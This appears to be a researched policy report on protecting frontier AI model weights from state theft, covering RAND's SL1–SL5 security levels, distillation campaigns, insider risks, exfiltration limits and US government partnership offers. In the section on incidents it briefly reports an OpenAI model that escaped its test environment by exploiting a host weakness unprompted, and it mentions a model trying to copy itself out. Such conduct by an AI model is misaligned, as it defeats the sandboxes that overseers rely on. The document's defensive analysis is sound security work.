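# What private AI developers concede to states in exchange for protecting model weights

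## What is being protected and what is being exchanged

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, build models at or near the most capable level of the day. Most of them keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models instead. Foreign intelligence services have reason to want the weights, and a company that doubts it can keep them out may turn to its own government. Governments can help, but they also have their own interests in the models, and a developer that accepts help may end up accepting background checks on its staff, inspectors on its premises or limits on whom it can sell to. It is hard to tell how much of this is conceded in exchange for protection, because the same governments also buy from these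 companies and regulate them.

### Why one stolen copy matters

During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance. Developing a leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. The weights are the product of that spending on computing time, data and research. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, gave this as their reason for paying special attention to weights, in a passage that *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) reproduces. They noted that a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost only "in some (though not all) cases". Running a large model takes many specialised chips, which Mahmood (2026) lists among China's weaknesses in *China's Illicit Campaign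 to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional committee. However, running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice a theft, and it cannot take the copy back if it does. The closest comparison is with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that a hosting site can delete its copy of such a model, which stops casual users, but that anyone who has already saved the file keeps it, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. The same is true of an intelligence service that has stolen a model, and in that case there is no hosting site that could delete a copy.

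A thief who copies a model's weights leaves most of the developer's safeguards behind. The developer screens requests with software on its own servers, and its staff look for suspicious accounts and can close them, but none of this applies when the thief runs the model on other machines. The model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in the weights, so it is copied with them. However, Bengio and colleagues report that people who hold a model's weights can undo its safety training by training it further on harmful examples. A developer that plans to publish its weights can prepare for this, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data, which can work ten times better against such retraining than defences added afterwards. A developer that always meant to keep its weights private may not have taken such precautions.

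Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so free downloads would probably erase a thief's lead in about that time. This limits the commercial value of a theft, but a thief could still do a lot of harm in a year if the stolen model is the first to be good at something dangerous. A thief could also use the copy to practise attacks on the developer's model. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones, and a stolen copy of the model that the developer is still selling should work better for this.

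### Stolen methods and distillation

People say "stealing AI" of at least two other things, and help with guarding weights does rather little for either.

Training methods can also be stolen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes these as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They are very valuable: between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A company can keep its weights on a few well-guarded machines, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and one conversation can be enough to leak them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes by which methods might leak, and the experts they consulted rated the routes that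 run through people as highly feasible even for weak adversaries. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method, but can run a stolen model at once. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

The best-known case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft for taking thousands of pages of confidential AI material for China's benefit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A federal judge threw out the espionage convictions that August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge held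 that evidence of an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government. The trade-secret conviction stands, though Ding is appealing it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case did not involve model weights, but it is good evidence that an insider can take a company's methods. It is much weaker evidence of how Chinese state operatives work, which is what Mahmood used it to show in April, before the ruling.

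The other is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this legitimately with their own models. In the hostile version, a rival opens accounts under false names, sends questions in bulk and trains its own model on the answers. The weights never leave the developer's servers, so the rival gets only an imitation, which may come close to the original on the tasks it asked about.

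The fullest official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint warning from the US signals-intelligence agency, the civilian cyber-defence agency and the federal investigators. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", partly through a grey market of resellers that hides where the requests come from. Anthropic, in figures that Mahmood cites, counted over 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. To counter distillation, the agencies recommend watching for odd patterns of use, quietly degrading the answers given to suspects, and sharing information with other companies. Stronger security around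 the weights would not have stopped any of this extraction. Anyone weighing an offer of government help should therefore ask which of these losses it would prevent, and should not treat the large distillation figures as a measure of how often anyone steals weights.

### Who the thieves are and what is on the public record

Bengio and colleagues say the possible thieves of weights range from amateur hackers to states. American discussion is mostly about China. Mahmood, who works for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank, names compromised insiders and hacking as the two most serious routes. He argues that they reinforce each other, because an insider can tell hackers where to look and help cover their tracks. He cites Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that broke into major US broadband providers, as evidence of Chinese hackers' ability. His evidence of Chinese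 interest in AI companies is that another group from China sent carefully personalised deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff.

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025. Since then, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. For a limited set of accounts, the intruders reached "secrets [digital keys and passwords], datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting. A Chinese-language account by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. These were customers' half-trained models, not a frontier developer's product, and no one blamed a state. Greig (2026), in *AI company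 Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators traced the first break-in to a criminal group that was after money, and that Fireworks saw both as part of a wave of attacks in which hackers hijack companies' access to AI models. The weights may have been incidental. There is still no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier developer's finished model.

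Mahmood told Congress that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights. His source is a 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI, and he gave no company, model or date, so this is hearsay and deserves little weight. The lack of confirmed thefts in the public record is also weak evidence, because a state that had stolen a model would hide the fact, its victim might never find out or might prefer not to tell customers, and a friendly government that knew could well keep it classified. Developers therefore have to reason from what attackers are able to do. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

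### What each side wants

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would do most for AI security. The answers included several things a company might want from a government: classified intelligence about attackers, vetting suited to people who handle sensitive AI systems, and public money for security measures that no company could justify commercially. The experts gave the highest ranking to a national strategy for deterring states from theft and sabotage, which a company cannot provide for itself. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and governments, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that the firm could profit from some of their recommendations. Their enthusiasm for audits and testing therefore calls for caution, but the conflict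 of interest matters less for their point about intelligence. Bengio and colleagues also say that governments hold classified information about threats that AI developers do not have access to.

The state and the company both want to keep the model weights away from the state's rivals, but the state often wants more. Its armed forces and spy agencies may want to use the model, its officials may want to see what an unreleased model can do before anyone else does, and it may want a say in who else gets it. Sometimes a single policy combines protection with demands. NSPM-11, the US presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 on AI in national security, offers developers security help and sets terms for the government's suppliers.

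### Conditions, contract terms and orders

A developer's concessions come about in different ways, and an invented company, Larkfield, can illustrate them.

A formal condition is something a developer must accept, by law or agreement, to receive protection. For example, an intelligence agency might offer to brief Larkfield on how a foreign group breaks into data centres, but only if the employees who attend have passed a government background investigation.

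A contract term is something a developer accepts in order to sell to a government. Larkfield licenses a model to the defence ministry under a contract that lets the ministry use it for any lawful purpose. The clause would be there even if Larkfield had never asked for security help. If Larkfield finds the clause intolerable, it can give up the sale and still go to the briefings.

A unilateral order is one that a government imposes under its legal powers, whether or not the developer agrees. For example, the trade ministry forbids Larkfield to offer its newest model in certain countries. Larkfield can comply or go to court, but declining the briefings would not restore its access to customers there.

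A newspaper might report that Larkfield gave up control over military use and part of its foreign market in return for protection from spies. Larkfield did make those concessions, but it agreed only to the background investigations in exchange for the briefings. A rival that turned down similar briefings because of the story would lose the intelligence and gain nothing, since it would remain under the same trade order. It is just as easy to overlook a concession that is part of the exchange. If the agency in practice briefs only companies that already hold defence contracts, then accepting the clause about lawful use is also a condition of protection, even though the clause appears in a sales contract and no rule links it to the briefings.

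A useful way to identify what a developer concedes in exchange for protection is to consider which obligations would go away if it turned down the help. Written terms are only part of the evidence, because officials can also apply pressure informally. They can hint that cooperative companies will hear about threats sooner, or get a "voluntary" agreement by letting it be known that the alternative is an order. Where there is such pressure, the treatment of companies that refused is better evidence than the text of the agreement.

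### The order of the decisions

Larkfield first has to decide which attackers it needs to keep out. RAND's scale for protecting weights runs from SL1, for amateur attackers, to SL5, for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A company that only wants to stop criminals may not need a government's help. If Larkfield does need it, it has to find out what help is available and from which agency. The choice of agency matters because the one that knows most about foreign hackers may also spy or want to use the model itself.

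Larkfield must then decide whether to accept government clearances for its staff and buildings, and questions about its foreign investors. After that, it must decide whether it can work under the security rules and inspections that defence contractors accept. Cloud computing companies faced much the same choice when they began to store government secrets, so Larkfield can look at what they agreed to. The next decisions are harder because they concern the models. Larkfield must decide whether to let officials test them before release, and how much influence to allow over their use, their publication and the research behind them. It negotiates an agreement only after making these decisions, and the agreement should include the terms on which it can leave.

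## Whether a developer can stop a foreign state on its own

A developer acting alone probably cannot stop a foreign state that is among the most capable and treats the theft as a top priority. A well-run company can expect to keep out criminals, and one that accepts a lot of expense and inconvenience may keep out the routine operations of foreign intelligence services. This assessment rests mostly on expert judgement because the public record is thin. National security experts interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

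### How RAND built its scale

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from that report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The report first sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level describes what it takes to stop one class.

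| Attacker | Staff | Time | Budget, up to | Starting advantages | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person with limited skill | Days | $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| Professional opportunist | One capable person | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | SL2 |
| Crime syndicate | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | SL3 |
| Insider | Usually one employee | Varies | Far less than a syndicate | Legitimate access | SL3 |
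| Routine operation by a leading state | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4 |
| Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The most capable states can run more than 100 routine operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A developer worried about China, for example, would therefore face an operation with 1,000 people and a billion dollars only if the Chinese government chose its model as one of those few top targets, and the developer is unlikely to hear of that decision.

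The researchers listed 38 ways of getting closer to a set of weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, breaking the system that controls access, bypassing that system, attacking through the AI software or the model itself, reaching data or networks that seem out of reach, getting physical access to machines, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people. They included a method if there was evidence of its real-world use, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had stayed secret.

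The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). The researchers then assigned each defence to the lowest level at which attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters, and adjusted the results over several rounds of discussion.

Every method of recruiting or pressuring people scored 5 for top-priority state operations. The scores assumed an average technology company with only SL1 defences, and "success" meant getting a step closer to the weights, which is far short of stealing them. A 5 therefore does not mean that theft is almost certain. The scores are good evidence that an ordinary company is exposed, but much weaker evidence about a company that has spent years preparing.

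The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's lists for SL4 and SL5 are a compromise between these views, so a developer that implements every SL5 measure still cannot be sure it is safe.

### What the upper three levels require

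SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and authorised researchers normally work through software that makes copying hard. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The company also needs a programme for spotting dangerous insiders, an elite outside team to attack its systems, and two layers of security that should each hold if the other fails completely.

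At SL4, the level meant to withstand routine state operations, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The weights are kept in a physically separate setup, with special-purpose devices guarding its connections. Hardware limits the data those connections can carry out in a year to a small fraction of the weights' size. The security team has about 100 people, at least ten with hands-on experience of state-level hacking, and it can veto product decisions. The company vets its investors and maintains four independent layers of security. RAND suspected that no standard cloud service could provide the necessary isolation.

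SL5 allows two ways to store the weights. One is a completely isolated network, from which at most 50 gigabytes may leave each month, with approval from several people. The other is a tamper-proof hardware module that can run or fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. As far as RAND knew, nobody had built such a module for AI. SL5 also requires armed guards, a ban on working alone with the system, mathematical proof that key components behave as designed, and eight independent layers. Even with these measures, RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers, whereas it says a system at the lower levels "can likely" stop its attackers.

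RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible", that some of the work might take years, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community. The work that might take years is mostly engineering, such as designing the hardware modules and rethinking how to build data centres. But RAND refers developers to government for advice and information, including counterintelligence support for staff, lists of trustworthy hardware suppliers, and specialist guidance on secure rooms and tamper-proofing. RAND did not think a government had to hold the weights or even accredit the building.

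### What has changed since 2024

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by the SL5 Task Force, is the most detailed attempt at a plan for implementing SL5. The task force is a non-profit whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from AI developers. The draft is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It therefore concentrates on what takes longest to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

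Their design places "weight enclaves" inside a network with no connection to the outside world. These are groups of machines that hold the weights and run only software that the company has tested and signed. Each enclave stays within a single facility. The rooms follow the US rules for handling the most sensitive intelligence, with no windows or wireless devices and with shielding against stray radio signals. Thiergart and colleagues also consider sabotage, theft of research, and an AI model that tries to copy itself out, whereas RAND looked only at theft of the weights.

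They do not know whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites against a leading state, or whether anyone can reliably detect hostile material hidden in incoming data. Current AI chips also fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on the host computer's processor, and chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from their security claims. A developer cannot fix this alone and has to persuade suppliers years in advance. They also leave open whether private staff vetting can ever be good enough, or whether a government has to take part.

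RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic. It concludes that companies could now use proven technology to build SL5 data centres that only run finished models. Its design splits the system into strictly separate parts and uses devices that let data flow in only one direction. Because the design also limits connectivity, fixes the software and restricts physical access, the researchers recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This narrows the 2024 conclusion without overturning it. A developer could protect one finished model this way, but training the next model or serving the general public is a different problem. The researchers were also still asking others to begin detailed design and prototypes, so their claim rests on engineering analysis and no working site has yet confirmed it.

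Official standards are at an earlier stage. The agenda for a July workshop, published by the US standards agency NIST (2026), lists presentations of the SL5 draft, an SL3 standard from RAND and a data-centre framework from CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models with developers. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the same month, looks for gaps in the security of AI data centres but gives only basic recommendations. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* compares existing standards with the needs of a data centre that has a single owner and tenant and trains frontier models. It is limited to that case because each additional type of owner, hardware or use multiplies the problem. A developer that rents space in several companies' buildings would probably find the problem harder.

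Proposals for government involvement vary in ambition. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests only that companies may in time need advice and support from intelligence agencies, especially at the top end of SL4 and at SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, which would give the US government and industry the option of using SL5 if it became strategically important.

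### What developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish policies on how they manage severe risks, and such policies should cover protection against theft. The policies are a poor guide to which attackers a company can stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores cover risk management as a whole, so they do not rank the companies' security, and a company may do more than it promises.

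Most companies left themselves discretion in their policies by using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and they tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them. Some later revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking them, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A RAND study of compliance regimes describes much firmer security rules for nuclear and chemical companies.

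When the wording is this loose, readers should check which attackers a promise excludes. "Sophisticated attackers" could mean a crime syndicate with $1 million or a state with $1 billion. It matters just as much whether the promise covers attacks by employees, and whether it covers states that target the company specifically or only those that attack many companies at once. A developer's board or a government can rely very little on a commitment that doesn't specify these points.

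The industry's closest thing to a joint view comes from its security staff. Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former chief information security officer at Google DeepMind all contributed to the SL5 draft. In it, Thiergart and colleagues write that government involvement "may ultimately be necessary" where private methods fall short. But they also say that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft, so this is not a company commitment. Gekker and colleagues go further, arguing that AI developers face state threats that no single company can handle.

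### Two incidents and the effect of AI

Two incidents in October 2026 are relevant to this question, though no one reported that weights were taken in either. In the first, eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* reports, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

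The intrusion is strong evidence that attackers can get into a leading developer through a supplier's software, since a startup is a far weaker opponent than a state. It is little evidence about the defences around the weights, because RAND's design already assumes that attackers will get into the ordinary office network. Salary records and private messages could still help a foreign service plan a theft by helping it work out who has access, who is short of money and who is unhappy at work.

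The second incident was the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* reports that the company saw no sign of access to weights. If the accusation is true, it shows that an employee could spy on the company's leadership, but a recorder in a meeting room can capture only plans and methods, not a terabyte file of weights. The accusation alone is also not evidence of foreign espionage.

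RAND defined its attackers partly by headcount, on the assumption that a difficult operation needs many skilled people. If AI agents such as Cathedral's can do some of those people's work, a crime syndicate can attempt operations that once required a state, and a state can run more operations at once. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own analyses, groups associated with states already use AI tools in their hacking.

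Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws and write safer code. A frontier developer has the advantage of using its best model on its own systems before outsiders can access it. But it has to find and repair every way in, while an attacker needs only one, and repairs to chips and buildings are slow even when an AI finds the fault quickly. AI systems inside the company are also potential insiders. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an early example in which an OpenAI model could not finish a test because of a bug. The model searched the network for the cause, found a weakness in the machine it was running on, and used it to break out of the test environment without being told to.

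### The case for managing alone

A developer that wants to keep its distance from the government has a serious argument, because weights are easier to guard than most secrets. Few people need to read them directly, and a company can keep them in a small number of places. The files are also enormous, so a thief has to move a great deal of data through exits that the company controls.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, has a model of one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). RAND noted in 2024 that some frontier models were already at least that large. The time needed to copy the model is its size divided by the connection speed, so a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection needs about 13 minutes. The table shows the effect of three limits that RAND suggests. The first is a single server that can send out 400 kilobytes an hour. The second is the SL4 limit on a protected setup, which is 5%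 of the weights' size per year, or 50 gigabytes here. The third is a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of 50 researchers.

| What the thief copies | 400 kilobytes an hour | 50 gigabytes a year | 50 researchers' full quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model (1,000 GB) | 285 years | 20 years | 20 months |
| A compressed version (250 GB) | 71 years | 5 years | 5 months |
| A quarter of the compressed version (62.5 GB) | 18 years | 15 months | About 5 weeks |

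The second row assumes that Larkfield stores each weight in 16 bits and that the thief keeps only four, which RAND says can still give decent performance. The third row reflects RAND's warning that a quarter of some models might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to treat a model as at least ten times smaller than it is when they set a limit. If Larkfield did so, the yearly allowance would fall to 5 gigabytes, and even the smallest useful theft would take more than 12 years.

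A delay much shorter than 20 years would be enough for Larkfield. If free models catch up with the best closed ones in less than a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, holding a thief up for five years removes most of the theft's value. The 50-gigabyte limit delays the thief long enough in every row, though only just in the last. The researchers' quotas are too loose in two of the three rows, but to exploit them the thief would have to control all 50 accounts and use them constantly without anyone noticing.

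The calculation assumes that the data leaves through the capped connection, but a thief might carry out a storage device or find another copy. In *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, where a cap on the data centre's connection does not protect them.

It also assumes a single protected setup. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1,600 bytes, or roughly 400 fragments of text, a second, which might serve ten customers at once. To run a popular service, Larkfield would need thousands of setups, each with its own limit. A thief who controlled 1,000 of them could take a different slice from each and have the compressed model in under two days. This helps to explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought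 them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Given these figures, the first group seems to be right about a research laboratory, and the second seems to have a point about a public service. Limits on volume also do not stop distillation.

Hardware encryption covers part of the gap. A company can encrypt stored weights quite easily, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them, because methods for computing on encrypted weights are still too slow for large models, according to Anthropic's paper on confidential inference. The practical alternative is confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine cannot read. A thief who took over the server would then find only encrypted files. RAND's experts disagreed about a great deal, but they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. Current chips,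 however, still have the weakness that Thiergart and colleagues found.

The last part of the argument is that developers may be able to outspend an attacker. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. The strongest attacker RAND considers, with a budget of a billion dollars, does not look unbeatable by comparison. A rich company can also hire people who used to do this work for governments.

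### The case against

RAND points out that states develop their hacking tools and access once and then use them many times, so each extra operation costs far less than the whole effort would suggest. Comparing budgets is therefore misleading. States also tend to know methods that defenders have not discovered, and the developer has to pay for protection against these as well as the known ones.

The limits on outgoing data also depend on people and equipment that the company does not fully control. Someone has to install the hardware that enforces the cap, and someone has to be able to change it. RAND's experts saw insiders as one of the largest risks, and Larkfield's options against them are limited. It can interview job applicants and their referees and monitor how employees use its systems, but it cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with a foreign service. If that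 service threatens an engineer's parents abroad, Larkfield can perhaps provide a bodyguard, but it has no diplomats and no power of arrest. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five-tier vetting scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances.

No developer makes all of its own chips, network equipment and software, so a state can also tamper with a component long before it reaches the data centre. A developer can test what it buys and use several suppliers. A government may already know which supplier a foreign service has compromised, but that knowledge is usually classified.

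Companies may also spend too little on security. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, argues that they will, because much of the harm from a theft falls on the country and on competitors. It judges that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and adds that building security in from the start is easier than adding it later. Even a developer with enough money to defend itself may rationally decide to spend it on more chips instead.

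Past thefts give some support to the view that a developer cannot stop a foreign state on its own. The conference talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes how China stole many of the designs of the F-35 fighter, a project with more than $50 billion of intellectual property. However, the F-35 was a government project, and its contractors worked under government security rules. RAND also counts several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches. These cases show that states are very capable of stealing secrets, but they give little reason to think that government protection would prevent it.

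The case against is therefore strongest where it identifies something that only a state can do. Better chips, narrower connections and stricter access are engineering problems that a company can solve with money, time and cooperative suppliers. It cannot buy secret intelligence about who is targeting it, the powers to investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government would, or a credible threat of retaliation against the thief. Larkfield can probably get most of the way to SL4 without these, but they are likely to matter a great deal against a top-priority operation. However, RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is foreign. It warns that companies have a much harder time where intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil. A developer in such a country can hardly ask those services for protection.

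### What tight security costs in research speed

Security at these levels changes how researchers work. RAND notes that many common methods for debugging a model or studying its internals give full access to the weights, which breaks the rules even at SL3. At SL4, a change to the code that handles the weights has to wait for review, perhaps for 24 hours. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security checks because it depends on too much outside code, so the company would have to harden it or write its own. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow researchers the most.

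The SL5 draft goes further by banning interactive programming inside the weight enclaves, so a researcher who wants to try a small change must first get the code tested and signed. Anything too large for an enclave's capped connection must travel between sites on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres, which would severely handicap a company whose computing power is spread over many sites.

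Protecting methods as well as weights places a heavier burden on a developer, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At their top two security levels, a company might have to restrict researchers' travel and their contact with colleagues in other teams. They suggest that a developer could reasonably protect the two at different levels, such as SL4 for weights and something close to ordinary good practice for methods. Larkfield might prefer this split if it fears that secrecy would drive away its best researchers.

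Some of the burden may ease over time. Thiergart and colleagues apply the strictest rules only to the enclaves and allow quick experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. They also expect SL5 to matter most to a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. Much of the model's value would then come from work inside the company, so disconnecting it from the internet would lose less revenue than it would today. Under their plan, Larkfield would therefore pay for suitable buildings and chips now but accept the slow working conditions only once the threat justified them.

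Larkfield would still have to choose when to tighten its security, and its competitors might not follow. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risks relative to their rivals' and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. A company that tightens its security alone slows down while its rivals keep working at full speed. It could avoid this only if its rivals accepted similar rules, either by agreement or because a government required them to.

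## What governments offer and which agency provides it

The US government's three-sentence offer to help AI developers guard their models is in section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gives the heads of the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA (the US signals-intelligence agency) and the office that oversees all US intelligence agencies 120 days to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies". The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting staff, joint security research, better protection for data centres, and technical support of the kind defence suppliers receive.

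Section 4(c) does not require a company to make any concession to qualify, such as selling to the government, opening its models to inspection or getting clearances for its staff. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), also presents the partnerships as an offer.

However, the partnerships only "may" include these six kinds of help, so an agency can give a company one of them and withhold the rest. The help also depends on Congress providing the money, and the memorandum gives companies no enforceable right to it. Larkfield, the invented developer, could not sue if the NSA turned it away or briefed a rival first. The president also ordered a classified annex, which may contain further terms, and each agency can set conditions in its own agreements. The lack of a stated condition is therefore good evidence that the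 White House set no general one in public, but weak evidence of what an agency will ask for in negotiations.

Another part of the memorandum does link protection to sales. Section 3(b) tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the government's policies for AI suppliers. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year for reasons that include "threat intelligence sharing", presumably because ending a company's contracts could also cut off the exchange of warnings. A developer that quarrels with the Pentagon over military use might then depend on a temporary exception to keep receiving them. This applies only if the warnings are shared under one of those contracts, so Larkfield would do better to receive them under a separate agreement.

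### The six kinds of help

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking and how. It ranges from a list of network addresses that hackers use, which a company can block automatically, to a warning that a foreign service is trying to recruit a particular engineer. Agencies get some of it from intercepted communications and informants, and they usually remove anything that would reveal the source before sharing it. An agency might therefore advise Larkfield to drop a supplier without explaining why. Security firms also sell threat intelligence, which they gather from clients' networks and public records. This is probably enough to defend against criminals, but private firms cannot lawfully intercept a foreign ministry's communications.

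States can uncover threats that companies cannot, as in the scandal that ended Jensen Huang's time as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Huang admitted in November 2026 to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) says US officials reportedly learned from surveillance that she was passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think company secrets were compromised. Huang kept his access to the president and senior officials while intelligence agencies were raising alarms about the relationship, which suggests that warnings protect a company only if they reach somebody able and willing to act on them.

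A developer gives up nothing to receive a general warning. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) covered one in September, a joint warning about distillation that any company could read. To warn Larkfield about threats to it in particular, an agency has to know what to look for, so Larkfield would have to supply its network addresses, the names of its main suppliers, and perhaps the names of the few employees who can copy the weights. After a break-in, the agency would want the logs. For distillation, which section 4(c) explicitly covers, the useful evidence is records of suspicious accounts and what they asked. Some of those accounts will turn out to belong to innocent customers, so Larkfield would be giving their questions to an intelligence agency.

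In a joint red-team exercise, a team tries to defeat a system with the owner's permission and reports how it did so. The memorandum does not define "AI red-team exercises", which could mean breaking into the network that holds the weights or getting a model to misbehave. Larkfield can hire good red teams for both, but a government team can add knowledge of how foreign services operate, including methods that no security firm has seen. However, this kind of help exposes the most, because the team needs to know how the defences work and its report in effect explains how to reach the weights. An exercise on the model itself also requires access to the model, possibly before release.

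Companies already do a lot of vetting on their own. Ma cites Reuters figures, compiled from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs, showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, while OpenAI went from nine to 22 in a year. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Citing the *Financial Times*, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and that Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its own staff. Former officials bring their skills and judgement to a company, but they lose access to government files when they change jobs.

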